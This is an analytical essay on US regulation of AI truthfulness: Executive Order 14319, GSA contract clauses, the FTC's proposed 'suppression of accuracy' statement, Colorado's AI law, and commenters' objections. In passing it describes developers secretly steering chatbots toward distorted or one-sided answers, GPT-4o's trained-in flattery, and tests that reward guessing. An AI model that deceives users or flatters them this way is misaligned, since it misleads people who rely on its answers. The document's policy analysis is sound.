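A developer's resistance to a truthfulness standard should depend on how it expects to fare without one. After the Walters ruling in 2025, American developers could reasonably hope that existing law would seldom cost them much. Their position has since become less secure. Volokh and Bambauer consider whether lawsuits over chatbots' false statements could become numerous and costly for AI companies, and Adams has let one proceed that rests partly on what a chatbot said about itself. Even a company that wins has to pay lawyers and hand over internal documents.

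A clear standard might then look attractive if it came with a safe harbor, a provision that protects a company from liability as long as it meets the standard. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over false statements to cost it $30 million a year. It would gladly spend $10 million a year on compliance if that ended the lawsuits. If they continued regardless, the same standard would simply add $10 million to the bill. Developers could therefore oppose a standard in one draft and support it in the next, when only the legal protection had changed. (Trade groups did ask for safe harbors in 2026.)

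Companies whose models seldom guess could accept such a bargain most easily. Google's Gemini 4 Argon declines to answer far more often than its rivals, so Google might support an error limit too strict for a competitor to meet, provided it also covered the kind of claims Google now faces.

Some safe harbors would leave people defamed by chatbots worse off than others would. The Munich judges considered a rule under which Google would have to check an overview only after someone complained. They noted that Google would have lost even under that rule, because it had not checked this overview against its sources. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, since a person whom the AI had subtly misrepresented might then have no remedy against anyone. A safe harbor like this would protect a company from liability for a first mistake, but not for refusing to correct it. Wolf River would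 still have recovered nothing for the contracts it lost before it discovered what Google was telling its customers.

Without a safe harbor, companies may protect themselves by saying less. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects answer engines to stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. A small firm with a common name could then avoid being defamed but be left out of answers, even when a customer was looking for what it sold.

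## The US government's truth-seeking and accuracy rules

In July 2025 the US government made truthfulness a condition for the language models it buys. A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to treat secretly steering AI systems away from accurate answers as consumer deception. President Donald Trump ordered both measures, which deal far more with political bias than with ordinary error.

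### Truthfulness as a condition of sale

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

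Read literally, the first principle is as strict as China's 2023 draft, because it makes no allowance for honest mistakes. But Trump also told the White House budget office to account for technical limitations when writing the detailed guidance.

The order gives three examples of AI models going wrong. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, which fits Google's Gemini in early 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it would do so for other races. A third told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Only the first is a factual error. A rule against false statements would not have covered the second, which is unequal treatment, or the third, which is a moral judgment.

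The two principles can also conflict. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. A model that accurately summarised the research on either could satisfy the first principle, yet an official could still think it breached the second.

The budget office issued detailed instructions on 11 December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by its director, Vought (2025), tells agencies to ask every vendor for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a way for users to report output that violates the principles. Agencies can also ask about the model's standing instructions, its safety filters, the vendor's own tests for bias, and any changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of other governments, including US states. Agencies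 had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The memo sets no maximum error rate and does not require agencies to test models themselves. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. But if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system.

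### Why few developers resisted

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, published a draft clause for AI contracts. The draft met substantial opposition from industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and GSA published a softer version in June.

The March draft made contractors pay the removal costs, with no cap and no chance to fix the problem first, although Trump's order had allowed them a reasonable time to do so. The June draft caps the costs and requires the government to give written notice and explain its finding. It also protects trade secrets and exempts models embedded in common products such as word processors. GSA dropped the reference to DEI but kept the requirement that models be truthful and avoid "ideological dogmas". The March draft also banned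 foreign AI components and gave the government a sweeping licence to use contractors' systems, so opposition to that draft is a poor measure of how much companies minded the truthfulness terms.

A developer had little to gain from attacking the principles openly. Large developers produce most of the required documents anyway, and a vendor can disclose a model's ideological judgments by sharing the model's standing instructions or test results. A company that advertises accuracy would also look odd fighting a requirement to be truthful. Refusing the terms would keep a developer from selling to almost every civilian agency.

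All federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Department of Defense, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The department had reportedly demanded the right to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". The dispute was not about truth-seeking, but it showed other vendors that a disagreement with one department might endanger their business with every federal agency.

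Developers' silence is therefore weak evidence that they approved of the rule. They may have stayed silent only because they expected to satisfy it with a few documents, however demanding its wording.

### From marketing to deception

On the day the budget office issued its memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which was meant to limit state AI laws. In July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a bill's ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Kevin Moriarty, who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, describes the order as an attempt to achieve the ban's goal without Congress in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). The order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

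The FTC published its proposed statement on the "suppression of accuracy" on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered to their decisions.

The FTC believes that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. It quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The same companies warn users that their chatbots make mistakes, but that warning is about how well a system performs and gives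 users no reason to suspect that the developer wants some of the answers to be wrong.

The FTC then argues that consumers rely on this promise when they ask about their health, money or relationships. It cites a finding that consumers accept AI output without fact-checking it "over 90% of the time", according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The figure doesn't show why people seldom check, and many of those answers may have mattered little to them.

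The FTC therefore thinks a company probably deceives its customers if, without telling them, it deliberately steers a system toward an objective they did not ask for and would not expect. Its main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The company's motive makes no difference to the FTC. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists profit, public pressure, employees' politics and compliance with state law as possible motives.

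The weakest step in the FTC's argument is its claim that AI products implicitly promise unbiased answers. In an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the FTC refused to treat a company's mere silence about a danger as deceptive, because that would expand the idea of deception "virtually without limits". It now avoids that problem by finding an implied promise in the product itself. As Moriarty points out, users might just as reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products for their benefit rather than an advertiser's, or to use their personal information only for the purpose they gave it. If the FTC's reasoning holds for ideology, it should hold for those expectations too, and AI companies would face much more regulation than Trump's order seemed meant to create.

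### What the FTC would allow

Hallucinations caused by technical limits would not count as deception, though a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur. The proposal does not clearly separate routine safety training from ideological steering. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

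A company that steers its system could avoid liability by telling users what the system is for. It could, for example, sell an openly progressive or conservative chatbot. But the FTC would not accept a notice "buried in terms of service", and a single notice might not be enough if later advertising gave a different impression. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

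Companies would have to guess how to word their notices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), it is unclear whether a notice that a system's output complies with applicable law, including laws against discrimination, would suffice. A firm that adapts another company's model has a harder task, because it may not know every objective the original developer trained into the model.

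### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

The state law the Trump administration had most in mind was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original version, Senate Bill 24-205, required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex. In Executive Order 14365, the administration accused Colorado of making companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. Moriarty notes that the law did not expressly require this. The FTC is concerned that a developer afraid of liability might alter accurate output to even out results between groups.

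Suppose a lender uses a model to predict who will repay a loan, and the model rejects applicants from one racial group more often than others. The developer adjusts it to narrow the gap. If the original predictions were right, the adjustment makes them less accurate, and a lender who paid for accurate predictions might well want to know. But perhaps members of that group defaulted more often in the past because lenders charged them higher interest. Then the adjusted model may better predict whether they would repay if charged the same rates as other borrowers. A regulator would have to examine the model and its data to tell whether the developer had reduced accuracy or improved it.

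xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, arguing that the original law was unconstitutional. On 24 April the Justice Department joined *xAI v. Weiser* on the company's side. It argued that the law compelled developers to discriminate and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Three days later the court ordered Weiser not to enforce the law, or any legislation amending it, until the state had finished writing detailed rules and the court had ruled on the challenge.

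Colorado soon replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which the state House passed by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May and which became law on 14 May, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and centres on disclosure and consumer rights when AI systems help make important decisions. It uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

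The revision did not satisfy the FTC, which wrote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns". In particular, it objected that an AI company could still be liable for discriminatory outcomes that its customers caused, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains.

A federal demand for accuracy could help xAI. The company already advertises Grok as truth-seeking, and arguing that fairness laws make AI less truthful could help it escape a duty it dislikes. Arnold & Porter expected some other developers to welcome the FTC's theory as a defence against the growing number of state AI laws, even though the proposal would expose them to federal enforcement.

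### Can the FTC override a state law?

The FTC concedes that its governing statute does not expressly preempt state law. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, had made the same point in a March letter. The FTC relies instead on implied preemption, under which a federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with a federal ban on deceiving them.

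A conflict between state and federal law is clearest when nobody can obey both. Here a company apparently can, by adjusting its model for Colorado and telling users it has done so. Steptoe suggests that its clients do this. The FTC would then have to argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purposes of the federal one, a looser test that courts have narrowed. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called that kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

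The two parts of the proposal therefore work against each other. If a short notice is enough to avoid deception, federal law has hardly any conflict to resolve. If the notice must be elaborate and constant, the case against Colorado is stronger, but developers everywhere must also give that kind of notice for any other objective that users would not expect. No court had tested the theory when the FTC published it.

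### Steering and negligent falsehoods compared

The government's case is strongest if one leaves Colorado out of it. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argued that AI answers have become a consumer protection issue because people now depend on them for financial, legal and medical information. Users can look up a date they suspect is wrong, but checking individual answers won't easily reveal that a developer has trained a chatbot to favour a sponsor or a political party. Hidden steering also pushes millions of users in the same direction, unlike random errors. The lawyer Bilal Sayyed criticised other parts of the proposal in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), but accepted that it addressed a real concern and rested partly on well-established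 law.

In principle, the FTC could also enforce such a rule without deciding what is true, by comparing what a company told its customers with what its records show it was training the model to do. This would test the company's honesty. Evans and colleagues wanted to test the system's statements instead, so the two approaches give different results in ordinary cases.

| Case | Rule against negligent falsehoods | FTC proposal |
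|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives an outdated voter registration deadline that it could have checked | Violation | No violation, unless the company misrepresented its error rate |
| A developer secretly trains a chatbot to give false answers about history | Violation | Probably a violation |
| The developer does the same but displays a prominent, lasting notice | Violation, unless the answers themselves carry suitable caveats | Probably no violation |
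| A developer secretly trains a chatbot to mention only true facts that favour one party | No violation | Possibly a violation |

Covering the last case is an advantage of the FTC's approach, since critics of Evans and colleagues had complained that a system could mislead people with selected truths. But the first case is far more common. The proposal would not have helped the Nevada voters who got wrong deadlines from chatbots, because nobody had steered those chatbots toward the wrong answer. Under the proposal, a developer with a careless product would be safer than one that deliberately changed a few answers to reduce discrimination.

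The distinction between steering and error is also less clear than the proposal suggests. Kalai and colleagues showed that developers' tests reward guessing, so a wrong birthday may result partly from a developer's decision to pursue a high accuracy score. GPT-4o's flattery was unintended, but OpenAI chose to train the model on users' thumbs-up ratings. The FTC could call such errors technical limitations or the result of an objective that users did not know about. Developers would have good reason to prefer the first description, but the proposal gives them little idea which one the FTC would choose.

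### Who would decide what counts as distortion?

Moriarty reads the proposal as a rule about what companies claim about their chatbots, which would leave the chatbots free to express any political view. But a company accused of distorting its chatbot's answers will usually reply that they are accurate. If a chatbot attributes a gap in wages to past discrimination, the FTC can't show that the developer made the answer less accurate without taking a position on what the accurate answer is. The company's records might settle the matter if an employee had written that the answer was false, but not if the employees sincerely believed it.

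The people who would make that judgment are not politically independent of the president who asked for the policy. The FTC approved the proposal 2–0, with no commissioners left from the opposing party. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson said public comments would help the agency write a policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI (FTC, 2026). The FTC had already warned Apple News in February that its selection of news might deceive users, according to the Cato Institute's *Public Comment re*.

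Ferguson had earlier taken a narrower view of the FTC's power over chatbots. When the FTC referred a complaint against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, to the Justice Department, he dissented, arguing that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but around the same time three states accused Snap of advertising its chatbot as safe for teenagers when it gave them dangerous advice. Moriarty considers this a straightforward case of deception. If the FTC's complaint was similar, Ferguson has been more willing to act against progressive bias than against harm to children.

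The purchasing rule raises the same fear of capture. In comments on GSA's June draft, the privacy group EPIC and three other organisations objected that the draft does not define "historical accuracy" or "objectivity" and lets the government judge compliance with its own benchmarks (EPIC, 2026). An administration could use that discretion to threaten developers with cancelled contracts unless they change their models to suit its politics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which joined those comments, made a similar case against the FTC proposal and warned that the government could become the "arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026).

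A later administration could use either measure for the opposite political purpose. It could decide that a model that played down systemic racism was suppressing accuracy, and demand a notice or threaten a contract. Evans and colleagues had suggested having several separate judges to guard against this, but the agencies that buy AI answer to the president, and the FTC is also following a president's order. American companies can ask a court to reject the FTC's view, a protection that Chinese companies lack. They would probably argue that choosing what a model says is protected speech, and the FTC would answer that it is regulating only misleading commercial claims.

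The FTC has not yet taken that dispute to court under this theory. According to BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical, and the exception concerns an ordinary false claim about what a product could do. BCLP also notes that a policy statement is the least binding of the FTC's tools and that the FTC had not previously sought public comments on a draft of one.

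The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. A final statement would not itself create a new legal duty. The FTC can already sue under Section 5, but it would have to persuade a court that AI companies made the promise its argument depends on.

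## Who opposed the US accuracy proposal and on what grounds

Trade associations, think tanks, civil liberties and consumer groups, and 21 attorneys general commented on the FTC's proposal. Almost all objected to it, but few defended inaccurate AI. Most wanted the FTC to keep suing companies that make false claims about AI products, and the attorneys general thought the proposal was too lenient on ordinary errors.

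Three trade groups asked for changes to the proposal rather than its withdrawal. NetChoice (2026) represents large internet businesses, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) represents more than 1,200 members, most of them small, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) represents small software and device makers.

Free-market groups were more hostile, although they share the Trump administration's dislike of state AI laws. They included the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Cato Institute, TechFreedom (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026, *Comments of TechFreedom*) and R Street (Purnell and Thierer, 2026, *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*). Civil liberties groups made many of the same constitutional arguments, in The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) and in filings by the ACLU (2026) and by Public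 Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026).

Consumer and civil rights groups were more concerned with discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), which eight other organisations joined, all wanted the FTC to withdraw the proposal. So did the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026) and Free Press (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026). The State Attorneys General (2026), led by Massachusetts, urged the FTC not to adopt it. Only the Foundation for Defense of Democracies clearly supported the proposal, and it wanted the proposal to go further.

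| Commenter | Interest | Main argument | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Large internet companies, including xAI | Accuracy is too vague a standard for AI output in general | Cover only output presented as fact; add safe harbors |
| Consumer Technology Association | Technology companies of all sizes | People should be free to choose AI with other aims | Cover only systems that claim solely to give facts; protect safety measures |
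| Association for Competitive Technology | Small developers | Ordinary design choices are not deception | Require evidence in each case; keep hallucinations exempt |
| Szóka and colleagues | TechFreedom, a think tank wary of regulation | AI answers are mostly non-commercial speech | Keep to the FTC's traditional limits |
| Purnell and Thierer | R Street, a free-market think tank | The FTC would be policing speech by algorithm | Address only state laws that obstruct interstate commerce |
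| Washington Legal Foundation | Free enterprise and limited government | Government is a poor judge of ideological disputes | Withdraw |
| Cato Institute | Free markets and free speech | State laws threaten speech, but a powerful FTC is also a risk | Show restraint |
| The Future of Free Speech | Free expression | Deception law covers only claims that can be proved false | Bring no cases that interfere with expression |
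| Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation | Digital rights | The government would become the arbiter of truth | Withdraw |
| ACLU | Civil liberties | AI speech has constitutional protection, but AI discrimination does not | Do not adopt |
| National Consumer Law Center | Low-income consumers | Correcting bias makes AI more accurate | Withdraw |
| Consumer Federation of America | Consumers | The FTC is serving a political agenda | Withdraw; prosecute false claims |
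| Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | Civil rights | The FTC cites no case of deception caused by obeying state law | Withdraw |
| EPIC | Privacy and state consumer protection | Obeying a state law is not deception | Rescind |
| Jindia and colleagues | Free Press, a media policy group | The FTC would suppress views it dislikes | Abandon; prefer transparency and audits |
| State Attorneys General | Enforcement of state law | AI output is never neutral | Do not adopt |
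| FDD | National security | Hidden foreign influence also misleads consumers | Extend to foreign state sources |

None of these comments comes from an AI developer in its own name, and it is unclear whether any developer filed one. xAI belongs to NetChoice, whose comment quotes xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but the group says it does not speak for every member. Developers can oppose an accuracy rule through a trade association without doing so in their own names, so it is hard to tell from the comments how individual developers differ.

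### Whether accuracy can be a standard

NetChoice argued that accuracy is not "a coherent enforceable standard". It said that a language model produces text by probability, so a rule requiring it to be right every time would be based on a misunderstanding of the technology. It also argued that many questions lack a single right answer. The group contrasted "Which atoms form a water molecule?" with "How did the universe begin?", and pointed out that judges often draw different conclusions from the same facts.

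Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation made the argument more carefully. They said accuracy is easy to define for a system that diagnoses a disease, because doctors can supply the right answers, but harder to define for one that ranks job applicants. They think asking whether a language model as a whole is accurate makes no more sense than asking the same of a search engine's algorithm.

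They also denied that a neutral model exists before developers interfere with it. A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but is bad at answering questions and may not stop when it should. To make it useful, developers have to decide which answers to reward, often by asking people which ones they prefer, and those decisions reflect somebody's values.

This is a serious problem for the FTC, which needs some idea of what an unsteered model would say, but less of one for a rule that judges statements. The three groups concede that individual facts in a model's output can be right or wrong. Anyone with the official dates can count how many registration deadlines a chatbot gets wrong, and AA-Omniscience does much the same for other facts. Randomness doesn't rule out a standard either, since a factory's output also varies and its customers can still set a maximum defect rate.

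The Washington Legal Foundation doubted that officials could separate fact from opinion. In its example, anyone can identify Ronald Reagan as the fortieth president, but historians can explain his election by inflation, the hostage crisis in Iran, Jimmy Carter's weakness or Reagan's charm. The foundation asked which of those explanations would show ideological bias. The example shows that a judge should leave many questions alone, but a judge could easily check whether Reagan was the fortieth president.

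A judge under political control may rule wrongly even on easy questions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, yet the Trump White House has accused a former official of "falsely and baselessly" denying that it was stolen. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Trump's nominee for director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, would not say who had won. The government's disease control agency also calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", although the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee had reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause it.

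Limiting the rule to checkable facts would therefore address most of the complaint about vagueness but not the fear of capture, since applying the rule would still require a judge free from government direction.

### Safety measures and products with other aims

The trade groups worried that the proposal could penalize ordinary safety work. The FTC would not count hallucinations as deception, but it might treat an undisclosed safety measure as deliberate steering. NetChoice thought this was backwards, because a company could face more legal risk for training its chatbot to refuse help with a cyberattack than for letting it make things up. The FTC had already made an exception for cybersecurity, and NetChoice wanted a similar one for all good-faith efforts to prevent harm.

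The Consumer Technology Association gave the example of a user who asks whether bleach can be mixed with ammonia. It said the purely factual answer is "yes", whereas a safer answer would explain that the mixture produces a toxic gas. The example is weak because the warning is also true and makes the answer more informative, so no sensible truthfulness standard would forbid it.

Refusals are a better example because they withhold true information. The rule that Evans and colleagues proposed permits them. The FTC's proposal is harder to apply to them because it depends on what the developer was trying to achieve and whether users would have expected it.

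The association drafted a detailed safe harbor. It would protect measures against illegal content and unrequested graphic material, as well as good-faith filters to comply with the law or stop fraud and security threats. The FTC could grant these protections without giving up much. But the association also wanted the FTC to presume that consumers expect filters against "offensive, or hateful content". People disagree about what is hateful, and a developer could describe much of the steering that worries the FTC as such a filter.

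Both groups also defended products with aims other than accuracy. Consumers might want humour, imagination or opinion, just as the users who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted warmth. The Association for Competitive Technology added that the "best output" differs between a creative-writing tool, an assistant for children and a security product.

A standard can easily exempt such products, but what else it exempts depends on the wording. The Consumer Technology Association would apply the FTC's framework only where a system "purports to solely deliver factual information" and consumers could reasonably rely on it. Read literally, this would exempt every general-purpose chatbot, since they all write poems as well as answer medical questions. NetChoice would base the exemption on the output instead, which would cover the medical answer and exempt the poem. This is much closer to what Evans and colleagues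 intended.

All three trade groups wanted the FTC to distinguish developers from deployers. NetChoice described a start-up that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model. The model's developer may never learn that the assistant exists and cannot show the assistant's users a notice. Because the start-up writes the advertising and designs the screen, NetChoice would make it responsible for telling the public what the product does. The Association for Competitive Technology, whose members are often in the start-up's position, would not hold the start-up liable for hidden features of a model it neither controls nor describes.

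Each rule is reasonable, but together they could leave nobody responsible. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model to favour a sponsor, and a start-up builds a shopping assistant on it. The developer promised the shoppers nothing, and the start-up did not know about the sponsor. NetChoice thinks the technical documents that developers give their business customers are enough. Those documents would protect shoppers only if the developer had to disclose the sponsor in them and the start-up had to tell shoppers.

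### False speech and editorial choice

The think tanks and civil liberties groups relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, and on two Supreme Court cases.

The first, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), concerned Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who falsely claimed to have received the Medal of Honor. A federal law made such lies a crime, and the court struck it down. The main opinion, which four of the nine justices joined, held that a false statement does not lose its protection merely because it is false. The Washington Legal Foundation quoted the opinion's warning against "Oceania's Ministry of Truth", the propaganda office in George Orwell's novel *1984*. But the opinion also accepted laws against fraud, defamation and perjury, in which a falsehood does some further harm. *Alvarez* is therefore a greater obstacle to a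 general ban on false AI statements than to a rule against cheating customers.

The second case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), arose from laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that choosing and arranging posts is expression. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as bias against conservatives, and the majority wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private speech. The ACLU argued that if moderation policies are editorial choices, so are the rules OpenAI sets for its models in its Model Spec, such as answering factual questions from reliable sources.

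The comparison is plausible, but *Moody* did not concern text written by AI. A moderator applies a company's rules to existing posts, whereas a model produces new text that the company may not have foreseen. The Washington Legal Foundation itself noted that programmers can't always predict a model's answers, which makes it harder to treat each answer as the programmer's opinion.

Opponents also make an argument based on users' rights, which does not depend on anyone at the company having an opinion. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the government to deliver communist propaganda mailed to them, because readers had a right to receive it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say this right extends to people who use chatbots, and that users also express themselves when they write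 and revise prompts.

Szóka and colleagues wrote that when an AI system answers a question, its developers are speaking. A company that accepted this would find it harder to disown a false accusation by its AI in a defamation suit. Google tried to disown one in Munich by arguing that its AI Overviews showed other people's content.

### False promises about products

The best reply to the constitutional objection is that the government already punishes false commercial claims. Speech that merely proposes a sale gets less constitutional protection than other speech, and misleading advertising gets none. The FTC has acted against Workado over the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Evolv over its weapons scanners. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation called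 such cases the correct use of the FTC's power.

Opponents argued that the new proposal would judge the product itself, not just the advertising. They asked the FTC to imagine the same policy for newspapers, which few people would call consumer protection. An agency would announce that newspapers promise to report the truth, and would require any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

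Szóka and colleagues described how the FTC had handled this problem before. In a 1967 case against Rodale Press, it challenged advertisements promising that readers of a health encyclopaedia would find "the answer to any health problem", but not statements in the book itself. In 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to do so without judging its news.

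In a more recent case, the publisher Agora Financial had advertised a book that described a treatment for type 2 diabetes. The court found only two claims that the FTC could pursue. The first was that the treatment had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it dealt only with diet. The second was that scientists had proved it could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although Agora had no evidence of any such test. The court would not decide whether the treatment worked.

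By that reasoning, the FTC could sue a developer that advertised a false error rate, but it would have much more trouble suing over a phrase like "truth-seeking AI companion". Szóka and colleagues regard such phrases as puffery, vague boasting that courts do not expect anyone to take literally. For the same reason, a federal appeals court in 2020 rejected a suit by PragerU, a conservative media organisation, over YouTube's lofty statements about free expression.

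They are right about the slogans but less convincing about deliberate deception, which a company's own records might prove. The Association for Competitive Technology accepted that a company could break the law by secretly making answers less accurate than consumers had been led to expect. Szóka and colleagues also accept that a chatbot may deceive people if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest.

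The Future of Free Speech warned that constitutional limits still apply when a case is called fraud, citing *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003). But in that case the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers for allegedly misleading donors about where their money would go, so the decision supports narrow fraud claims at least as much as it limits broad ones.

The FTC would also need evidence of what customers believed. Its figure for how rarely people check AI output comes from an Anthropic study in which 8.7 per cent of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. The National Consumer Law Center pointed out that the study could track only 11 of 24 recommended behaviours and would have missed any checking people did elsewhere. The center also cited a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 76 per cent of Americans said they could trust AI only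 some of the time or hardly ever.

The poll doesn't settle the matter either, because it measured trust in general. Neither side has produced a survey that asks about hidden aims.

### Compulsory notices

The FTC would let a company avoid liability with a prominent notice, but the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed required notices in advertising if they contain "purely factual and uncontroversial information". In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply that rule to a notice about abortion that California made pregnancy clinics give.

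A notice that a chatbot is "not designed to give the best answer possible" would be hard to defend as uncontroversial. Szóka and colleagues observed that developers make their choices because they think the answers will be better. The notice would make them criticise their own product in the government's terms.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the proposal turns a rule about advertising into a rule about design. In an ordinary advertising case, a company can stop making the false claim. In this proposal, the FTC finds much of the promise in the nature of the product, so a company might have to alter its model or add the notice even if it changed its advertising.

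Notices might also fail in practice. The Washington Legal Foundation compared them to the cancer warnings required by California's Proposition 65, which so many shops display that most people ignore them. If the FTC never explains which notice is sufficient, every AI company has a reason to display the most cautious one. Companies might also reduce their chatbots' answers to what the foundation called "the blandest of beiges". The Future of Free Speech expected companies to adjust the answers to suit whichever administration was in power.

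### State laws and discrimination

Consumer groups, civil rights groups and the attorneys general mainly wanted to protect state laws. EPIC argued that companies can't be deceiving consumers by obeying a law passed to protect them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law noted that the FTC had not documented a single case of such deception. Although NetChoice wants Congress to override state AI laws altogether, it agreed that people expect companies to obey the law and asked the FTC to protect companies that do.

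These groups also denied that correcting bias makes AI less accurate. The ACLU described a LinkedIn system that recommended men more often than women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that would help employers find good candidates. But the State Attorneys General overstated this when they wrote that no adjustment made to comply with such laws reduces accuracy. Whether an adjustment reduces accuracy depends on the data, as in the case of the lender whose past customers had paid different interest rates.

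The ACLU offered a more useful distinction, between AI used to produce speech and AI used to make decisions. A chatbot's essay on American history is speech, but rejecting a tenant or a job applicant is conduct, which the government may regulate even if software makes the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a man who had been rejected for more than a hundred jobs pursue discrimination claims against the maker of screening tools. The FTC's proposal dealt with both kinds of system in much the same terms.

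The same comment mentions the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which comes close to a truthfulness standard and has survived constitutional challenges. It requires companies that report on people to landlords, lenders and employers to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. The FTC used it against RealPage, whose automated screening had linked some prospective tenants to other people's criminal records, and announced a similar settlement with RentGrow in July 2026. Like the European rule on personal data, the Act covers statements about individuals, but it applies only to reports used for certain decisions.

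The State Attorneys General also criticised the FTC for exempting hallucinations so broadly. In a footnote, they warned that developers may eventually be able to prevent many of these errors, and that any that remain would then result from design choices. Gemini 4 Argon suggests that this is already partly true. The attorneys general were thus closer than the FTC to Evans and colleagues on the central question of whether developers should answer for avoidable mistakes. The Association for Competitive Technology wanted to keep the exemption because a single error does not prove deception.

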